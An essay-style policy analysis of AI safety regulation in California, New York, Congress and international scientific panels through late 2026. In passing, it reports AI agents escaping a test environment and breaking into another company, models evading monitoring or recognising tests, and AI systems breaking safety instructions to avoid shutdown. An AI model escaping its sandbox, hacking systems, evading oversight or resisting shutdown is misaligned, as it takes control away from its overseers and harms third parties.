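New York reached a similar result. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which included a ban much like SB 1047's on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after securing changes that brought it close to SB 53, though New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as all built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Two governors with different advisers declined to ban the release of dangerous models but accepted disclosure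 requirements, which suggests that how much a law demands matters a good deal.

The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth, although the two are hard to tell apart because a lighter remedy is also a different one. To test them, a state would have to try a remedy that was different from SB 1047 but about as demanding. Anthropic's liability proposal might have qualified, but California never voted on it.

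Views of the risk may also have changed. In 2024, Li wanted more attention to bias and deepfakes. A year later, the group she co-led emphasised hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The difference may reflect evidence that emerged in between or the views of her colleagues.

### SB 53 after the first AI break-ins

SB 53's first serious test came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply, and that Wiener called this a mistake.

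This could happen because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control or the theft of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Under the July 2025 version, a loss of control that damaged property would also have counted, so a costly break-in might have qualified.

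SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to the attorney general within 72 hours. It is much less clear whether the bill would have prevented the break-in, because the ability to shut agents down helps only if someone notices in time what they are doing.

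There is still little public evidence about how the rest of SB 53 is working. The state does not have to publish its first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports until 2027. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) argues that companies' own risk reports consistently understate threats and leave out important information, and that outside evaluators should be the priority. Two other California laws deal with auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029.

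On September 18, 2026, Newsom issued an executive order in response to the incidents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. Agencies had two months to make recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors working inside AI companies, kill switches and broader incident reporting. The governor's office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in November, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

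Newsom said he accepted the danger when he vetoed SB 1047, but that doesn't show that only his view of the remedy changed, because people who accept the danger can estimate it very differently. Suppose someone expects remedies to work as well as Ann does in the first section's example, and initially puts the chance of harm at 3%. The costly remedy then has a net benefit of -0.5 and the mild one 0.45, so this person would veto SB 1047 and sign SB 53. If a series of incidents raised the estimate to 8%, the net benefits would be 2 and 1.7, and the same person, who never doubted that the danger was real, would want something like SB 1047 after all.

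Newsom has never given such a number, and he may have been responding to public alarm as much as to the evidence. An order that asks for recommendations also commits him to less than signing a law would. Still, the break-ins did more to revive the shutdown requirement than two years of argument about its design. The four professors had predicted that rejecting SB 1047 would look like a clearer mistake within a year, but it took two years. By mid-November 2026, California still had no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

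## The dispute of 2026 over slowing frontier AI in the United States

Whether California can ever enforce such a standard depends partly on Washington, where the parties in 2026 disagreed less about whether AI is dangerous than about who should slow its development and by how much. The heads of leading laboratories warned of catastrophe, and even the White House, which opposed regulation, gave companies a deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. Many of the parties also doubted the motives of the companies asking for a slowdown.

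### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use preemption to keep states from regulating AI at all. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate struck it in July, 99 to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. The vote is also weak evidence of what senators thought about catastrophic risk, since most state AI laws deal with other things, such as deepfakes and hiring.

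President Trump then turned to executive action. In November 2025 he called for a single federal standard and warned that without one "China will easily catch us in the AI race". The next month he signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, however, and Parekh (2026) reports in the technology industry newsletter *AI* that both Republican and Democratic states kept legislating.

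Congress has since moved away from preemption. In July 2026, Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would have set national rules on audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the two other major bills now before Congress. In the weekly briefing *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Hashim calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised version, but he and Trahan are still talking.

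Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI rules because it offered no federal rules in their place. He now argues that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

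### Proposals to slow down

Employees of AI companies made the first of the 2026 proposals. On July 28, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request was modest, since a government could help build such tools and never use them. But a company or country has little reason to slow down first without some way to check that a rival has slowed down too.

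In September, Amodei took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which alarmed him. The agents did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

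He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

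Amodei still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compared such research to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

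His reasoning shows how someone who already accepts the danger can change sides on a remedy. He had previously put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Recent events may have raised that figure, but the argument about bacteria concerns e, the share of the risk that a slowdown would remove.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. The government could block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Companies could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to develop later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this period. Amodei still called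 stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks AI can be built safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Keeping to 14 days throughout would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

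OpenAI published its own plan a few hours after Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people should limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Laboratories would agree on a series of limits and exceed each one only after showing adequate safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

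The yardstick they suggest, perplexity, comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, the pretraining loss. They measure it after a model has learned from a large body of text but before reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

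Laboratories already measure loss, so they could compare themselves without a new test. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who thought loss was a much better basis for limits than training computation. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently, which a limit on computation would not restrict.

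Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it alone. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes his three objections.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

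Companies could also cheat easily, by adjusting their training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Honest companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the more likely source of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

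Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, though some will be harder to measure in the same way at every company. Pachocki had already suggested using other measurements alongside loss. Both agree about the danger and think laboratories should hold back at agreed limits. They still have to settle which measurements would trigger a limit, and a limit based on the wrong ones might do harm.

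### Who could block a dangerous model

Members of Congress were slower to agree. In mid-September, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three Senate proposals. Kennedy, a Republican, wanted a kill switch; Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted to ban superintelligence; and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had a safety bill. Senators expected none of them to advance. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the impasse to a lack of consensus and Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

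Trump offered a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

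The three bills that now matter most are the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare how the three bills would set up and empower this regulator.

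On October 16, Politico published a fourth text, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

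| Proposal | Who could block a model | What it would take | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The new regulator | A finding that the model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Nothing, since a developer needs approval before release | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary | A judgement that the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Stay in force |
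| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | Some overridden |
| Amodei's November outline | A qualified agency | A finding of unacceptable risk, through a set procedure | Mostly stay in force |

The third column probably matters more than the second. Suppose everyone involved agrees with Ann, from the first section's example, that a new model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, the government would almost certainly lose in court, because a 10% chance of catastrophe at some unknown date does not prove that a disaster is imminent. Evidence about loss of control is likely to remain this inconclusive for some time, so the outcome would often depend on which side had to prove its case.

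Amodei's November outline is much stricter on this point than the bill his company was circulating six weeks earlier. Parekh thinks it amounts to "something close to a license to train", since an agency could stop a training run even if there were no imminent threat. Criticism of the leaked bill may have influenced him, and it is easier to be strict in an essay than in a draft law that needs votes.

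The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before any use, internal or external. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, could require companies to respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

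The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. In September, Amodei was worried about what might happen within 6 to 12 months, so the ordinary rules would take effect too late to address that even if Congress passed them at once.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with formal backing from both parties, and it has just one Republican backer. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The administration may be closer to the bills' supporters than it looks, since it already accepts part of what the bills would require but prefers to arrange it without a law. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current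 approach to releasing models, and a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### An international halt

The most demanding remedy came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and three colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

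The coalition would prohibit any training run that used more than 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the threshold at which SB 53 applies. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the proposed limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. To check compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and keep any group of more than 16 top-end chips in monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

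Limits on computation would not be enough, because better algorithms produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. The coalition would therefore also ban some research. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, since inspectors would have to interview scientists and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

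Scher and colleagues begin their case for the halt with the danger, citing the 2023 extinction statement, surveys of researchers and warnings from the heads of AI companies. They write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". But many people who accept all of this do not want a halt. Amodei signed the 2023 statement, and Scher and colleagues quote his risk estimate of 10 to 25%, yet he rejects even a pause.

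The argument also needs the premise, which Scher and colleagues state, that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so regulators could not do so either. Suppose Ann, whose expected loss is 10, compares a strict law that would remove half the risk with a halt that would remove nine-tenths of it. The law gains 5 and the halt 9, so Ann should prefer the halt only if its drawbacks exceed the law's by less than 4. Amodei thinks that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small", in which case a halt would add little. The disagreement that matters here is over how hard it is to make AI safe, and people who agree that AI might cause extinction can still disagree about that.

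Lifland, like Scher and colleagues but unlike Amodei, thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, not one or two. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

### What the opponents object to

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar and still advises him, has made the best-known case against these proposals. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or firm shapes rules for its own benefit. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that he made the same charge against Amodei's November plan.

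In September, however, Sacks did not object to slowing down itself. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he preferred to discipline them through product liability rather than an approval regime.

A reasonable answer to the question about permission is that a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. Still, Sacks had a point, since OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models later that month and Anthropic announced its own delays in November, both without a new law. His view on liability is close to that of Amodei, who also wants companies to be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable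 care, but thinks liability is not enough without regulation.

Sacks mainly distrusts the sponsors and dislikes an approval regime. It is less clear whether he also thinks the danger is small. "Fear-mongering" suggests that he thought Anthropic exaggerated it. But after the companies signed the September accord, he praised them for "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, which suggests that he saw some danger. His tone softened when he liked the remedy, as solution aversion predicts. However, agents had broken into another company between the two remarks, which might have made him take the danger more seriously, and he had a political reason to praise an accord that Trump had arranged.

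Trump doubts the remedy because he thinks that if the United States slows down and China does not, the danger will remain and America will lose its lead. His administration has still acted on the danger. Besides the accord and the deadline for auditors, it has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump has never publicly estimated the risk, so it is unclear whether his dislike of regulation has made him think it is smaller. The September accord came after the break-ins, which gave him a reason to act whatever he had believed before.

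The argument about China is stronger against a long unilateral pause than against a short delay. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If that is still roughly right, a unilateral pause of several years would give up the lead. The waiting period in Amodei's plan might not, since Lifland projects that it would delay the most important milestones by two to five months. Amodei would also protect the lead by restricting exports of chips to China. Because the American lead is short, Trump opposes slowing down and Amodei wants a short delay. Lifland accepts that the lead is short but infers that a safe slowdown requires a deal with China, so he wants a treaty.

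Parts of the industry have spent money to oppose regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund known as a super PAC, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. It campaigns for a national framework in place of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Hashim et al. cite an analysis by their colleague Veronica Irwin, who expects AI spending in the 2028 election to far exceed what both sides spent on the midterms.

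Such spending shows how much a donor cares about the remedy, but not what the donor believes about the danger. Brockman helped pay for a campaign against state regulation and then called for limits on superintelligence. These positions are compatible if he wants laboratories to set the limits themselves, and the November plan does not rule that out. As Parekh points out, Altman and Brockman name no government role or means of enforcement. The money did not produce a friendly Congress, although voters had many other issues to consider in November.

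Some people distrust Amodei without opposing regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and wants rules that change companies' incentives. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow while preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks and Karpf both suspect Anthropic's motives, but Sacks concludes that the government should do less and Karpf that it should do more. Even if a proposal came from a sponsor they trusted more, officials would still have to choose between their remedies.

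Others dismiss the proposals because they consider the danger greater than Amodei does. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once AI starts improving itself, it might need six more generations of models to become extremely dangerous. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Häggström wants the race to stop, and unlike most of the other opponents' complaints, his follows directly from his view of the danger.

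### What the proposals would cost their sponsors

If Sacks is right about regulatory capture, the sponsors should be asking for rules that cost them less than they cost their competitors, or whose benefits to them outweigh the cost. The employees who signed the July letter don't fit this pattern well. Many of them presumably hold shares in the companies they want to slow down, and they asked for tools that no single company would control.

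Anthropic's case is more mixed. Giving outside evaluators an employee's access to the company is a real burden, and Anthropic accepted it before any competitor had to. Its other voluntary measures look like a light burden. Lifland estimates that they would delay the most important milestones by weeks at most, and the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. Investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in an earlier issue of *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The week before, they had fallen below their initial price of $83. Investors may have expected a slowdown to protect Anthropic's position, but they may equally have been relieved that the company announced nothing more expensive.

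The best evidence for the charge is Amodei's own statement that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would appeal to a company in the lead. Lifland favours a cap on the computation used for research, but Amodei prefers limits based on capability and safety. A company that believes it is better at safety than its competitors would expect to meet such limits more easily.

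Other parts of the November plan would hurt the leading company most. The waiting period applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a company that was catching up might not have to wait. The leading company would also be the first to reach a capability threshold, and the government could then stop its training as well as its sales. Amodei would keep both liability and stronger state laws, which a firm trying to write its own rules would normally want to remove. These features do not look much like regulatory capture, but the leaked October bill does, because it would have made a model very hard to block and would have overridden some state laws.

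OpenAI gave up an advantage when it published its record of pretraining loss, because competitors can now see how well its models are doing. The limits themselves would constrain it little unless someone enforced them. If a limit became inconvenient, OpenAI could abandon it with some embarrassment, or stay under it by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who works for a direct competitor, also has an interest in the dispute, but anyone can check his argument that pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn later.

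Opponents of a slowdown also have financial interests. Parekh notes that a cap on computation would directly reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's chief executive has argued that the market already makes AI safe. These interests don't show whether either side is right about the danger, but they are a reason to check the details that would decide who benefits, such as which models have to wait and who has to prove that a model is dangerous. Anthropic could answer much of the suspicion about its motives by backing the SAFE AI Act with its liability rule and limits on growth intact, because both would probably affect the leading company first.

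## Scientific panels that describe AI risk without recommending policy

Many critics of the 2026 proposals distrusted the companies behind them. A scientific panel with no commercial interest and no proposal of its own should attract less suspicion. Governments have helped to set up two such panels on AI, and asked both to describe the risks without recommending policy. The best-known example of this approach is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

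### How the IPCC reaches agreement

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. Thousands of volunteer scientists review the published research about every six years, and the IPCC does no research of its own, as Pearce and Mahony (2023) explain in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. One working group covers the physical science, a second covers the effects of warming and how to adapt to them, and a third covers ways to limit warming. The scientists say how confident they are in each main finding, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

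Governments agree on the outline of an IPCC report before the authors start writing, and they comment on drafts. They then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line with the authors until every delegation agrees to it, which the IPCC (2024) calls "approval". Governments only "accept" the much longer underlying chapters, which means they agree that the chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced.

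De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes what happens when delegates object to a sentence. If only a few object, they talk to the authors in a huddle at the back of the room. If many object, two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, chair a separate group that may negotiate for days. If that fails, the delegates can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or delete the sentence. The authors once threatened to resign when governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice, and the delegates became more cooperative.

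Once a government has approved a summary, it cannot easily dispute the findings in later climate negotiations. But the most awkward findings may never reach the summary. During one approval session, delegates fought over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Several governments did not want it in the summary while they were negotiating the Paris Agreement. In 2023, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland tried to add that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear in the summary.

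The IPCC's procedures (2018) define a summary as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". IPCC authors may explain what a carbon tax would do but may not tell a government to adopt one. Mahony, in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, argues that people have to keep renegotiating where relevance ends and prescription begins. The Kyoto paragraph shows why, because whether a treaty has worked is a factual question whose answer helps one side in the next negotiation.

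A government can approve a description without committing to act on it. In 2018, the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming but stated in the minutes that it did not endorse all the findings. At that year's climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that "welcomed" the report. The four countries worried that others would use it to call for stronger action.

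### Two panels on AI

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition, published in February 2026, to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly because the UN was setting up a panel that could cover them.

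The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may not cover military AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

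| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Thousands of volunteer scientists | More than 30 writers, guided by over 100 experts | 40 appointed members |
| Role of governments | Approve the outline, and the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who give technical feedback | Appoint the members |
| Final say over the text | Governments and authors together | Chair and writers | Panel members |
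| Disagreement | Confidence levels for findings; footnotes or minutes for governments' objections | Authors describe differing views and gaps in the evidence | "Broad consensus", with no member expected to endorse every point |
| Full report | Every five to seven years | About once a year | Once a year |

Both AI panels can work quickly because they don't need governments to approve their text. The UN panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. But no government has endorsed the findings, so any government can ignore them without contradicting itself. Britain and China are listed among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 safety report, but the United States is not.

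Leaving out remedies allowed opponents to work together. Stuart Russell had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton had called a pause unrealistic, and Arvind Narayanan had criticised the letter for neglecting present harms. All three were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. But advising committed them to less than signing an open letter would, because the report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser, or even of Bengio.

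The two panels also overlap. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the safety report, and the UN panel cites that report as evidence. Agreement between the panels is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent groups would be. Bengio has also campaigned for particular remedies, including the pause and SB 1047. He may keep his advocacy out of his panel work, but a government that dislikes those remedies has a reason to distrust a panel he leads.

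### What the panels say about loss of control

The 2025 safety report by Bengio and his co-authors says experts broadly agreed that AI systems could not yet escape human control, but disagreed about whether they would become able to in the next several years. Some thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe. This fairly describes the disagreement among surveyed experts, but leaves out how many held each view.

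A year later, Bengio and colleagues still concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but said they were improving at relevant tasks such as working autonomously. AI models had also become more likely to recognise a test, so testing could miss dangerous capabilities. The report covered only evidence published before December 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. That fell short of loss of control, but it suggests that even a yearly report can fall behind.

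The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) was more alarmed. It concluded that the risk of losing control of AI agents grows significantly as they gain autonomy, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will obey their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

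The panel did not estimate how likely loss of control is or when it might happen. Ann, who puts the chance of harm at 10%, and Cat, who puts it at 2%, could therefore accept all of these findings without changing their estimates.

Neither panel says how much risk is acceptable or whether governments should pause AI development, license it or ban superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues state that they endorse no particular policy or regulatory approach. The UN panel follows its rule against recommending policy less strictly. It says that the shift to AI agents "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also calls a UN-based forum "one promising option" for talks between governments and developers.

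The way a panel describes a problem can favour one response. Both panels discuss an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act before the evidence is complete or wait for more. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and that waiting may leave people unprotected. The UN panel also mentions that early decisions lack a firm scientific basis, but the only harm it describes is that governments that wait may be too late to intervene.

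At the report's launch, Guterres gave governments the advice that the panel could not. "Do not wait," he said, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). When governments met in Geneva that month to discuss the findings, Bengio called for "a coordinated international and democratic approach," according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Both men were free to give their opinions, but their statements make it harder to convince a government opposed to international rules that the panel's work is only descriptive.

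### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, by accident or through deliberate misuse. They promised to study the risks together but accepted that each country might regulate AI in its own way.

The most concrete result came at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks were voluntary, but California and New York have since required similar ones from the largest developers.

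The Paris summit took place in February 2025, less than two weeks after the first full safety report came out. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

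Britain wanted the statement to say more about security, while Vance was worried about too much regulation, so the same change to the text would probably not have satisfied both. Neither government cited doubts about the safety report as its reason for refusing to sign. The statement also had little to do with catastrophic risk, so refusing to sign it did not mean rejecting what the two countries had accepted at Bletchley.

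The United States objected more strongly to the UN panel. The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but the United States insisted on a vote when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Inquirer also reported American fears that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies, and a complaint that the members were not selected transparently.

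These objections were about authority, not the size of the danger. The panel has no power to regulate, and it had not yet written anything. The United States was opposing remedies that the panel's reports might later encourage. Ukraine, which abstained, was instead concerned about the Russian-nominated expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to agree on rules for handling disagreements and to publish them. The panel's account of its work in July gives the number of meetings but no such rules.

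Guterres promoted the panel at the India summit in New Delhi later that month. SpaceDaily quoted him as saying, "Less hype, less fear. More facts and evidence." More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the summit's declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives. An American official there repeated that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The United States accepted a declaration that imposed no obligations on it but was unwilling to support a standing panel whose conclusions it could not control.

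The IPCC's long practice of not recommending policy did not protect it from losing US support. In January 2026, the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC and 65 other organisations that it called "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. It had already stopped funding the IPCC and nominating authors, as E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* explains. Still, a panel that told governments what to do might have lost the support of many more of them. The General Assembly probably would not have created an AI panel without a vote if the panel could have recommended a treaty.

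### Whether recommending a policy costs scientists trust

The usual argument for leaving out recommendations is that scientists who make them lose credibility. Beall and colleagues tested this with twelve articles by a fictional Dr Wilson, three on each of four topics. Some articles discussed an uncontroversial law, such as tax rebates for solar panels to address climate change, and others a controversial one, such as limits on coastal building to address severe weather.

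| Topic | Change in credibility from backing an uncontroversial law | Change from backing a controversial law |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| Severe weather | 0.28* | 0.26* |
| Climate change | 0.29* | 0.01 |

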